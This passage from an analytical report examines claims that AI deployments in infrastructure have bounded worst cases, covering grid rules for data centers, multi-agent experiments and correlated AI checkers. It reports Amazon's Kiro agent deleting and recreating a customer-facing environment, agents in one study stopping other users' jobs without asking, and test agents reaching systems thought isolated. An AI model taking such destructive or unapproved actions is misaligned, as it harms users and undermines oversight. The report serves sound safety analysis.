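For data centers, NERC also began with recommendations. When it asked grid companies how they were handling large computing loads, it found that most did not have adequate procedures. On May 4, 2026, it issued its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions":

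1. Collect detailed data on how each site behaves, including its battery and protection settings, and use it in grid models.
2. Study how much computing load each area can take, and what would happen if many sites dropped off together.
3. Review a site again when it grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
4. Test sites before they go into service, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10%.
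5. Fix weaknesses on the grid's side, and work with data centers to improve ride-through.
6. Install recorders that capture how sites behave during disturbances.
7. Set up direct communication between grid operators and data centers.

The first three actions address problems that tests of a single system miss. The third is particularly useful for AI because a building can change from a steady load to a fluctuating one while its grid connection stays the same.

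Despite its name, the alert only required grid companies to acknowledge it and report on their progress by August 3. They did not have to carry out the actions and faced no penalty if they didn't. The alert was not addressed to the data centers, which NERC did not yet regulate. The fifth action asks grid companies to ensure that ordinary faults do not cut off computing loads, but it excludes reductions that customers initiate themselves, which is how NERC classed the 2024 loss. For those reductions, it asks the companies only to seek improvements "where possible."

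Regulators are preparing mandatory rules. On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit its first standards for computing loads by the end of the year. The commission wrote that it wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines" (FERC, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026), and NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the commission in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

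However, NERC's first standards will not set minimum ride-through requirements. PJM expects those requirements in 2027. Under PJM's own, faster proposal, new sites of 50 MW or more would have to ride through voltage and frequency disturbances from January 16, 2027, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. Even if the commission approves the proposal, many of the data centers that dropped off in July 2026 could keep their present settings until January 2028.

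PJM says its rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had followed them. That seems likely, since the original fault was routine and cleared normally. But it depends on how each site's equipment behaves in practice, and Cheerla and Yogarathnam found that engineers still lack proven models of that behavior.

The 50 MW threshold leaves another gap. Fifty sites of 40 MW each, all built to one design, would be exempt from PJM's rule and could still remove 2,000 MW together. As of October, NERC's standards had the same minimum size and applied only to sites connected at 100 kilovolts or more. In May, NERC was considering thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kilovolts for registering such sites. A lower threshold would cover more of these groups, but also many sites that matter little individually.

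### An AI coding agent and a deleted environment

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, which can change software and servers by itself. The outage was much smaller than the failure of AWS's Virginia region that October.

Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Amazon's AI agent Kiro make certain changes to a system that customers used, according to The Decoder. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. The sources described at least two recent outages involving Amazon's AI tools.

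Amazon disputed the story. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson also said Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. Amazon said the second incident did not affect any AWS service that customers use.

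These accounts differ more about blame than about what happened. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a secondhand summary, connects them by reporting that Kiro normally needed approval from two people but had the same permissions as the engineer using it, which were broader than intended. If so, the agent chose to delete, and a human mistake allowed it to.

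Amazon has a point, because anyone with those permissions could have deleted the same environment by hand. But an engineer typing the command has at least one chance to reconsider. When an agent can act without approval, its permissions are the main limit on the damage, so a mistake in them matters more. The case also shows a weakness in calling a deployment bounded because a human must approve the agent's actions. The approval step depended on configuration, so a configuration error could bypass it.

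The interruption lasted almost as long as the October outage but did far less harm, because many of Amazon's other services needed the database that failed in October, whereas customers could run their businesses for a day without a tool for analyzing their bills. Amazon's division of its cloud into regions may also have limited the harm. Neither account suggests that the agent would have been more careful with a more important system.

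Similarly, AI agents in several 2026 tests reached real outside systems because the testers had wrongly assumed the agents were isolated.

### Failures that leave no public record

The public learned about Kiro's role because four people spoke to a newspaper. Amazon wrote an internal report on the outage but did not publish it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. A company has little reason to announce an outage that few customers noticed, and even less to announce one that its engineers prevented. The *Financial Times* article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that several engineers said their units were dealing with more incidents that needed a quick response to avoid an outage. These incidents show that a large cloud company can have many close calls without outsiders hearing of them, but they are not evidence that AI agents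 are causing more trouble, because the engineers blamed job cuts rather than AI.

The company responsible for a near miss may not recognize it. According to Power Magazine, when data centers disconnect, their own event logs don't show the resulting trouble on the grid as a problem, so the safe stop looks successful from inside the building. If Waymo had kept records of how long its cars waited for answers during the smaller outages, those records might have shown the queue getting longer, but passengers would have noticed only a short delay.

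These gaps bias the evidence in two directions. Unreported recoveries make AI deployments look more likely to cause harm than they are, and unreported near misses make the remaining safety margin look larger than it is. Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark traffic signals is unusual because it counts successes, but we can't calculate a failure rate from it because the company did not say how many cars stalled.

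The power industry may soon have better records than the other two. The recorders in NERC's sixth action would capture how a data center responds to every significant voltage dip, including dips where it stays connected. With enough recordings, engineers could estimate how often a site disconnects and which settings affect this, before the next large loss.

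## Experiments with AI systems that act together or on a grid

Incident reports seldom count the errors that did not spread. In an experiment, researchers can introduce an error, repeat the run and record how often it spreads. Most of the experiments in this section use language-model agents, which are AI systems that read and write text and can also run programs or message one another. None of the experiments uses real infrastructure. The agents answer questions, write small programs or share a calendar, and the grids are simulated.

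### One wrong notice in a team

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a changed data source in one agent's instructions, then counted how many of its teammates relied on it. They used six popular software frameworks for building agent teams. Two arrange the agents in a chain, two in a star around a manager, and two in a mesh where agents broadcast to one another. In five of the six, every agent relied on the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

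In the two star frameworks, an error that began with the manager reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached an average of 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. This agrees with the network theory, in which a failure at a hub does the most damage.

Xie and colleagues also fitted a model much like the branching process. In each round, an agent that relies on the error passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability β, and drops it with probability δ. While few agents have the error, it tends to grow if

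*βρ* > *δ*,

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. The fitted β ranged from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain, but δ was never above 0.025, so agents almost never corrected themselves.

If messages can travel in a loop, ρ is at least 1, so at these rates any team with a loop is far past the threshold. The experiment therefore can't show whether a team below the threshold would contain an error. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero and the formula predicts no growth, but an error can still pass to every agent in turn, as with any one-way dependency.

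The 100% figures are probably higher than an ordinary mistake would produce. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a model is more likely to accept a false statement in its instructions than a mistake from another agent.

### One agent's mistake or everyone's

A single error did much less harm in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), where teams of AI agents answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers tried six team layouts and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, and put false information either in one agent's input or in the input all the agents shared.

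Accuracy fell by an average of about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when all of them did. The drop also depended on the layout. With the shared error, one model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a layout with feedback.

Xie and colleagues counted agents that relied on an error, while Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers, and a team that already gets most answers wrong has less accuracy to lose. But the gap between the effects of a shared error and a single error is large, which suggests that common-cause failures deserve at least as much attention as cascades.

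Yu and colleagues then tried to predict the spread by measuring how each agent's output changed when its input contained errors, and combining these responses along the paths that messages take. Their predictions ranked the test conditions well, with a correlation of 0.84 between predicted and measured spread, compared with 0.47 for an estimate that skipped the intermediate steps. Testing components separately can therefore reveal something about the whole system, provided that the tests include faulty inputs and someone knows how the components are connected. The method was much weaker at predicting the size of the effect, which is needed to bound the worst case. Its average error was about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 for the simpler estimate.

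Errors can also take several steps to become noticeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five steps between an error's origin and its first symptom. In one agent system, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error, but the agents never used it. The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes.

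A shared input can do harm even when nothing in it is false. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each sent a request to one of two services or waited. A group completed the maximum of eight jobs if at least six requests went to service A and at least two to service B. If each agent picks A 74% of the time, a group whose agents choose independently completes 7.4 jobs on average. A group whose agents all make the same choice every time completes either six jobs or two, an average of about five.

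In some groups, all nine agents received the same random number, while in others each agent received a different one. With two of the models, agents chose each service about as often in both conditions, but the groups with different numbers completed markedly more jobs. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this difference, just as it would miss the combined effect of a home assistant advising thousands of customers to charge their cars at eleven.

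### Nobody in charge of the whole

Teams can also fail because nobody performs the check that would have stopped a problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis.

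The researchers compared one agent that wrote the whole program with a team of one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one module. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the other two.

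A second task used a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An operator could not have predicted the results on one task from either the single agent's result or the team's result on the other.

To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had a Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete sepsis program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents outperformed teams by 24 points, but by only 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviors. Agents in teams kept to their own modules and often ignored problems elsewhere or left them to others, which the researchers call *diffusion of responsibility*. This diffusion explained much less of the gap on the recommender task.

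The team did better with a *safety lead*, a programmer responsible for the whole program's safety who could change any file, and a *safety document*, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work. With both, the team returned to the single agent's level for every model on the sepsis task and for all but one on the recommender. The lead helped mainly by restoring the testing and fixing, while the document seems to have made each module more cautious.

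Several other, more obvious measures were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either. A company therefore can't rely on adding a second agent as a reviewer to limit the damage.

The network models don't capture this failure, because nothing has to spread from one agent to another and every module may be working as specified. The experiment is also limited because it used one company's models and a task with no fully right answer. The researchers treated the single agent's choice as the standard, but a team that favored the budget was still pursuing one of its two goals.

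### Agents that serve different people

Connected infrastructure has many owners, so its agents will often work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with a team of agents that each served one user and could exchange messages. It used 77 scenarios in four settings. The table gives results for two Claude models in three of those settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

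| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers share a release deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent patients share a full clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, the coordinator fulfilled one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

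In the budget setting, larger teams did less. In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% of the agents took some action, compared with only 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running some other models did too much, repeatedly stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without asking. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a good group result can hide harm to individual users.

More communication did not always improve results. In the budget setting, Opus 5 teams that could not exchange messages reached only 7% of the best outcome. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams without messaging successfully booked 81% of urgent patients, compared with about 70% for teams that could exchange messages. This fits the theory's point that a link can help or harm, although the mechanism differs from the one in the sandpile model.

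The clinic software also had a safe stop to contain stuck programs. It retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. With one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, calls to retired agents in the silent teams then went unanswered. In one set of scenarios, at least 63 of 1,045 urgent patients called back and reached nobody, and none of those callers had an appointment by the deadline.

Simple changes reduced most of these failures, though each setting needed different ones. In the clinic, telling teams to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from relatives raised the Opus 5 teams to 95% and the Sonnet 5 teams to 92%, both above the coordinators. In the budget setting, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when a lead ranked jobs by value.

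The results don't show that one coordinator is safer for infrastructure. Nobody tested a coordinator failure, which would have affected every user at once. Xie and colleagues' managers and Waymo's support team both show the drawback of relying on a hub.

### Two checkers that miss the same faults

A common answer to all these errors is to add a second checker. Suppose two AI systems each inspect planned changes to a grid, and each misses 5% of the faults. If they miss faults independently, both miss

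0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

But if the second misses 60% of the faults that the first missed, both miss

0.05 × 0.60 = 3%.

Out of 10,000 faults, one checker misses 500. Adding a second, independent checker reduces that to 25, but adding one similar to the first reduces it only to 300.

To see how similar real models are, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each model was wrong about a third of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, then *k* models are worth about

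*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent ones. The measured φ was 0.391, so nine models were worth 2.2. Even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%.

The same correlation gives a rough estimate for the two checkers. If each misses a share *m* of faults, both miss *m*² + *φm*(1 − *m*). With *m* at 5% and φ at 0.391, that is 2.1% of faults, so the second checker misses 42% of what the first missed. The 60% in the example corresponds to a φ of 0.58, near the top of the range that Kohli found between pairs of models. However, a correlation measured on questions that models often get wrong may not hold for faults they rarely miss. Kohli also used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and those people often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible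 readings.

Other studies support the same conclusion on questions with clearer answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. (This differs from the 60% in the example, which is how often the second checker fails when the first does.) When two checkers give the same wrong answer, people lose the warning that a disagreement would have given them. When both models were wrong, more accurate ones were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even if they came from different companies.

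In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly and the best single model answered 90.5% correctly, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 among three models' forecasting errors and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people.

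A second model still helps somewhat, cutting missed faults from 500 to 300. But anyone who claims a limit by multiplying the two miss rates needs evidence that the checkers miss different faults. This is more likely if the second check is of another kind, such as a power flow calculation.

### Hard limits on learned controllers

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) trained a controller on a simulated 14-node grid and added a safety filter. The filter simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if it would overload a line. Each test ended after 200 time steps, or earlier if the grid collapsed.

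| Controller | Steps survived, normal conditions | Steps survived after a forced line outage |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 164 | 50 |
| With the filter | 188 | 158 |

The filter increased survival by about 14% in normal conditions but tripled it after an outage, so a trial in normal conditions alone would have greatly understated its value. A redesigned controller that chose from a set of preapproved actions, with the filter screening its choices, lasted all 200 steps.

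However, the filter did not keep lines within their limits after an outage, when the peak load averaged 1.14 times the line's rating. The filter can block a bad action, but if a line is already overloaded, doing nothing may leave it overloaded. Limiting a controller's actions is therefore a weaker guarantee than keeping the grid itself within limits. The study is small, with only 20 runs per outage test. On a larger grid, every version survived to the end, even the one with no protection, so that test could not show whether the filter helped.

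An even simpler fallback rule in *RL2Grid* makes the controller do nothing unless some line is above 95% of its capacity. On the 14-node grid, controllers trained with one standard method lasted 7% of a simulated month without the rule and 86% with it, which suggests that much of the damage came from unnecessary actions. Even with such rules, controllers did poorly on the larger grids.

Training a controller to respect limits worked less well than imposing the limits directly. In *RL2Grid*, controllers penalized for violations during training performed poorly and overloaded lines more severely than controllers trained without the penalty. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) adapted AlphaZero, a method best known for board games that plans by searching ahead, and concluded that it also needs rules from grid experts. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement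 Learning* (2025), a simple "greedy" rule kept the grid safer than a standard learned controller.

### Language models as grid assistants

Language models are more likely to begin as assistants to grid engineers. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a task that engineers still do partly by hand, with 46 cases on each of two test grids. In each case, a power-flow calculation has failed to find a solution because the grid lacks reactive power, and the model must find adjustments that restore a solution. Such a failure can mean that the voltage would collapse.

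Models that could run simulations and see the results generally did better than models that had to propose all their adjustments at once. Splitting the work among three agents raised the cost without consistently improving the results. Each model attempted each case only once, so small differences between models mean little. A case counted as solved even if some voltages remained outside the normal range, and voltage quality was reported separately. An operator would want to know both, given the voltage problems in the Spain and Portugal blackout.

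The models in *PowerBench* (2026) did reasonably well on tasks about one device but struggled when the analysis covered several. Many failures came after the agent had found the evidence it needed. The same thing happened in the clinic, where the Opus 5 agent dealing with an urgent patient who missed the deadline often had all the relevant facts. Giving an agent more data may therefore not prevent its errors from spreading, and success with single devices is poor evidence that an agent will succeed with a network of them.

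How thoroughly an agent searches can matter as much as what it reports. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the most dangerous pairs of line outages on a 39-node grid, using a fixed number of checks. A hidden program recalculated the physics and scored the reports. The agents differed in which pairs they found, how well they used their checks, and how well they supported their reports with evidence. On the Polish grid, only about one pair in 1,300 caused further outages, so an agent could search carelessly, report "no danger found", and nearly always be right.

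Results for one model are also a poor guide to how its replacement will perform. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), one language model cleared every violation on the test networks, while another in the same software had a low success rate. Both models are now old, but a utility that swaps the model inside an approved assistant would still need to repeat the tests.

### Coupling that nobody has varied

These experiments do not test the network theory's most troubling prediction, that a small increase in coupling can turn gradual failure into sudden collapse. A test would need teams or systems that differ only in how much their members depend on one another, with some below the threshold and some above it. The teams are also small, with at most 52 agents, and in the percolation model the threshold is blurred even in networks of 128,000 nodes.

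Another reason the formula for two coupled systems is untested is that failures in these grid simulations can pass from the controller to the grid but not back. The controller keeps its own power and computing whatever happens to the grid, and Malik's controller also sees the complete state of the grid at every step. Researchers could change this by having any substation that loses power stop sending data to the controller.

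## Testing particular claims of a bounded worst case

Utilities and car companies are already connecting AI systems to infrastructure without waiting for such experiments. People approving a deployment have to judge the claimed limit on its worst case from existing evidence. Most official advice and law on the subject focuses on the deployment itself.

### What reviewers and authorities ask for

Thapa and colleagues define a bounded deployment as one whose designers deliberately constrain its authority, its connectivity and its "consequence radius", meaning how far harm can reach. The methods they list are narrow permissions, restricted access to tools, isolation, ways to undo a change, and human approval. These all apply to the AI system and the people around it, but the consequence radius also depends on the condition of outside systems, so a utility could adopt every method and still not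 know how far harm could reach.

They recommend bounded deployment as the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions. That is sensible, but there is little evidence on how far AI failures spread. Of the 226 sources they kept, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack or defense and only 23 with how failures spread between systems. They call this evidence "comparatively sparse" and attribute the shortage to the difficulty of observing such cascades. Their selection criteria also contributed, because they included accidents only where security was involved, which would exclude much of the research on power grids.

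In a Carnegie Endowment report published on December 3, 2026, Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. Any limit on damage that relies on a human operator would then weaken, perhaps so slowly that no one would think to retest it. They contrast a bank, where a failed model might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, with a utility, where the power might go out. The contrast is fair for a single alert, but if dozens of banks used the same model, a bad update could block cards across a country on the same morning.

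The most practical advice comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by nine government agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It covers the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. The agencies warn that AI can raise the risk of cascading failure by tying actions more closely together. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also advise operators to list every component that relies on the AI, keep a fallback to ordinary automation or manual control, and plan how to bypass the AI in an emergency.

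These steps would reveal much that tests of the AI alone cannot. But the guidance is voluntary, and its practical steps mostly concern the operator's own equipment, staff and suppliers. In its worked example, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk listed is that someone might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be worse, because a generator would stop without warning, possibly when the grid had no power to spare.

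The European Union's AI Act will impose stricter duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include AI intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment now in force has moved them to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI embedded in products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

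Much infrastructure AI may fall outside these rules. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the classification in May 2026 (Agence Europe, *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes them as a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. An AI system that monitors water pressure for danger would fit that description. One that decides how much power to send down a line might not, although its mistakes could do more damage. The Act's formal definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, so a regulator could still include the power system.

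Developers of high-risk systems will have to analyze foreseeable risks to health and safety, document how the system interacts with other hardware and software, and make it resilient to faults in its surroundings. Their analysis must therefore extend at least one step beyond the deployment. But the high-risk rules do not explicitly require developers to trace a failure through several companies' systems or add up the effects of many copies. In May 2026, NERC recommended a study of combined data center losses, which would come closer to this kind of analysis.

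### Seven questions about a claimed limit

The theory, records and experiments suggest seven questions for anyone reviewing such a claim:

1. What does the system feed, and what does it need? The answer should include advice that people act on, and shared services such as electricity and cloud computing.
2. Can its effects return to it? Only a loop can make failures keep growing between two systems that are each stable alone.
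3. What do the systems that rely on it do when it stops? In Korkali and colleagues' simulations, this decided whether coupling helped or harmed.
4. How many copies could act at once? The count should include every system that shares a model, an update, a data feed or a design.
5. How stressed could the surroundings be? A limit that holds on an average day may fail on the hottest one.
6. Can people act in time? Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the whole interval from the start of unsafe behavior to confirmed containment, including the time to check the alert and get approval.
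7. How does service come back? Reconnecting everything at once can cause a second disturbance.

Buying from several suppliers does not show how many copies of the same system a company depends on. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen on companies that use several AI providers. These companies may still suffer simultaneous failures, because systems that look independent often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions. Zurich, as an insurer, has an interest in such warnings, but experiments have also found that different companies' models make many of the same errors.

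A reviewer can use a quick multiplication to judge how much more checking a claim needs. If *N* copies can each change something by at most Δ, together they can change it by at most *N*Δ. Two hundred car chargers that each draw 7 kilowatts (kW) can shift demand by 1.4 megawatts (MW), which would not noticeably affect a national grid but might affect a single street's supply. When the total exceeds what the surrounding system can absorb on its worst day, something else has to limit the harm, such as delays, local backup or human intervention, and the reviewer needs separate evidence that it will.

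The table applies the questions to five common claims.

| Deployment | Established | True only under conditions | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room assistant that only advises | It cannot operate equipment itself | Bad advice does little harm if operators check it independently and can work without it | The worst case is one bad suggestion |
| Grid controller with output limits | No single command exceeds its limit | Damage stays small if the limits also cover total changes, the state of the grid and other controllers | Small commands have small consequences |
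| Robotaxi that stops safely | Stopping removes the danger from the car's own movement | Traffic keeps flowing if few cars stop at once and someone can move them quickly | A whole fleet can stop without harm |
| Data center that disconnects | A large grid can usually lose one site without serious trouble | Losing many sites is tolerable if their total stays within the grid's margin and they return gradually | Disconnecting affects only the data center |
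| Software that schedules home batteries and chargers | One device cannot disturb a national grid | A fleet is manageable if devices switch at different times and fail in different ways | A fleet is harmless because each device is |

### An assistant that only advises

An assistant with no path for sending commands cannot open a circuit breaker. The agencies' guidance favors designs that enforce this by sending data out from the control network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access back in. If the assistant crashes and the operators still have their usual screens, little happens.

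Harm that passes through a person's decision is harder to limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators prepare 10,000 switching plans a year and that ten of them are unsafe. The operators working alone miss two of the ten, while an assistant that checks every plan misses one. If the operators keep checking everything, and their misses are independent of the assistant's, an unsafe plan gets past both once in five years. If they stop checking the plans that the assistant approves, one gets through every year.

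Even the operators who stopped checking now let through fewer unsafe plans than before, which is a good argument for installing the assistant. But this is an average, which is weak evidence about the worst case. The plans the assistant misses may be unusual ones that do the most damage. The operators may also lose the skill to catch unsafe plans, a risk the agencies warn about, and then do worse than before whenever the assistant is unavailable.

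False alarms add to the problem. If the assistant wrongly flags 1% of the safe plans, it produces about 100 false warnings a year and nine true ones. Operators who learn that 92% of its warnings are wrong have reason to ignore them. This is why the agencies advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Operators could not work out the share of false warnings from a vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" alone.

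The assistant might also treat its own earlier advice as independent evidence. For example, an operator might copy its explanation into an incident ticket that the assistant retrieves months later. Labeling AI-written text in the records would prevent this. A utility could also regularly give the assistant a plan known to be unsafe and check that it flags it as unsafe, to guard against the kind of silent failure that misled operators in Ohio.

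The claim that bad advice will do little harm is reasonable with these precautions. Without them, the only certainty is that the assistant cannot operate the equipment itself. That does not limit what an operator might do on its advice, or what happens if neighboring utilities using the same assistant receive the same bad advice during one storm.

### A controller with limits on its outputs

Hard limits can prevent many bad commands, as Malik's safety filter did, but a limit on each command does not limit the total change. A controller that may raise a setting by 5% a minute can double it in 15 minutes, because 1.05¹⁵ is about 2.1. A second limit, on the total change since a person last approved the setting, would prevent this.

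Several controllers can also cause trouble together that none of them would cause alone. Suppose the voltage in a town is 4 volts too low, and one controller can correct the whole error in a single step. If two such controllers act at the same moment, they raise the voltage by 8 volts, leaving it 4 volts too high. Both then lower it, which leaves it 4 volts too low again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. With three controllers, the error doubles at every step, from 4 volts too low to 8 too high to 16 too low.

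In this simple model, if *n* controllers each correct a share *g* of the error at once, every step multiplies the error by

1 − *ng*.

The error dies out only if *ng* is between 0 and 2. A test of one controller with *g* = 1 would show perfect behavior, but two such controllers would be at the edge of instability.

Output limits keep the swing from growing without end but do not remove it. If each of the three controllers may change the voltage by at most 5 volts, the voltage ends up jumping between 8 volts too high and 7 too low. Taking turns solves the problem completely, because the first controller removes the error, leaving the others nothing to correct. Engineers can program this within one company, but two neighboring companies would have to agree on it, and each would first have to know that the other had installed a controller.

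A utility also needs to know what the equipment does when the controller stops. Holding the last setting is safe only while conditions stay similar. A setting that suited the grid at 3 p.m. may be wrong by 6 p.m., when demand peaks, so whoever makes the claim should state how long the equipment can safely hold its last setting. If the controller runs in a data center that draws power from the same grid, a blackout could shut down the controller just when operators need it.

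The most useful limit would forbid any change that broke the N-1 rule, whatever the size of the command. In the example of three lines serving a city, it would have let the scheduler raise the load on each line from 50 to 60 but not from 60 to 70. It would still depend on accurate measurements and a good model of the grid.

### A robotaxi that stops

The automotive standard SAE J3016 defines a *minimal risk condition* as the stable, stopped state a driverless car falls back to in order to reduce the risk of a crash. By this definition, a car that stops in the middle of an intersection with its hazard lights flashing can count as a successful fallback. The definition concerns the car's own safety, and the claim that stopping reduces the car's risk of a crash is well founded, although a stopped car can still be hit from behind.

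San Francisco's power cut showed that the claim doesn't extend to a fleet whose cars all need the same support team. How long the cars stay where they stopped also matters. Suppose 300 cars each need a person to drive them away, which takes 20 minutes including the journey to the car. Thirty people would need 200 minutes to clear them. If 200 of the cars could reach the curb without contacting anyone, the same thirty people could clear the other 100 in a little over an hour.

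A car's ability to pull over without a network connection therefore matters more than a faster support team, because the events that stop many cars at once may also disable the network. An earthquake would be the hardest test because it could knock out traffic signals, block roads and overload phone networks at the same time, and cars without a connection could not receive California's two-minute directive.

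The company could still make a fairly strong case that the harm would not exceed the scale of a city. Stopped cars don't supply electricity or communications, the two sectors where most recorded cascades began. A stalled fleet could lead to deaths by delaying emergency services, but it has no evident way to cause a national blackout. This city-scale limit is a much weaker claim than "the car stops safely", but it would be more useful to a city planning for emergencies.

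### A data center that disconnects

For a data center, the multiplication uses the number of sites in an area that would disconnect for the same reason. Using different voltage settings reduces that number only for shallower dips. Suppose 40 sites draw 100 MW each, and all of them switch to backup power when the voltage falls below 70% of normal. A dip to 65% removes all 4,000 MW. If the sites used four thresholds, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, with ten sites on each, the same dip would remove only 1,000 MW, but a dip below 40% would still remove all 4,000 MW.

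Varying voltage thresholds across sites would have done little on the evening in July 2024 when voltage in Virginia dipped to between 25% and 40% of normal, because a dip to 35% would still disconnect all the demand. Varying how many dips each site tolerates might have split the loss into smaller steps, but only requiring sites to ride through the dips would keep most of the demand connected.

The sites should also return gradually. If operators brought back 3,800 MW in blocks of 100 MW, one each minute, this would take 38 minutes, and each block would be an ordinary-sized change for the grid. Each site would need enough fuel to last until its turn.

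A data center's owner rarely knows whether a loop exists, since customers decide what to run there. If a utility's forecasting program runs in the building, losing the program could affect the grid that supplies the building. The utility could check for a loop more easily than the owner by requiring its software suppliers to say where their programs run and how long they can operate without grid power.

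So far, every documented loss of this kind has ended without a wider blackout. That supports the claim for losses up to about 3,800 MW on a grid as large as PJM's and in similar conditions, but not for a loss of 15,000 MW or for a weaker grid.

### Half a million car chargers

Many home car chargers draw about 7 kW, and software increasingly decides when they run, so that cars charge while electricity is cheap. One charger is harmless. If 500,000 of them switched on together, demand would rise by

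500,000 × 7 kW = 3,500,000 kW = 3,500 MW,

or 3.5 gigawatts.

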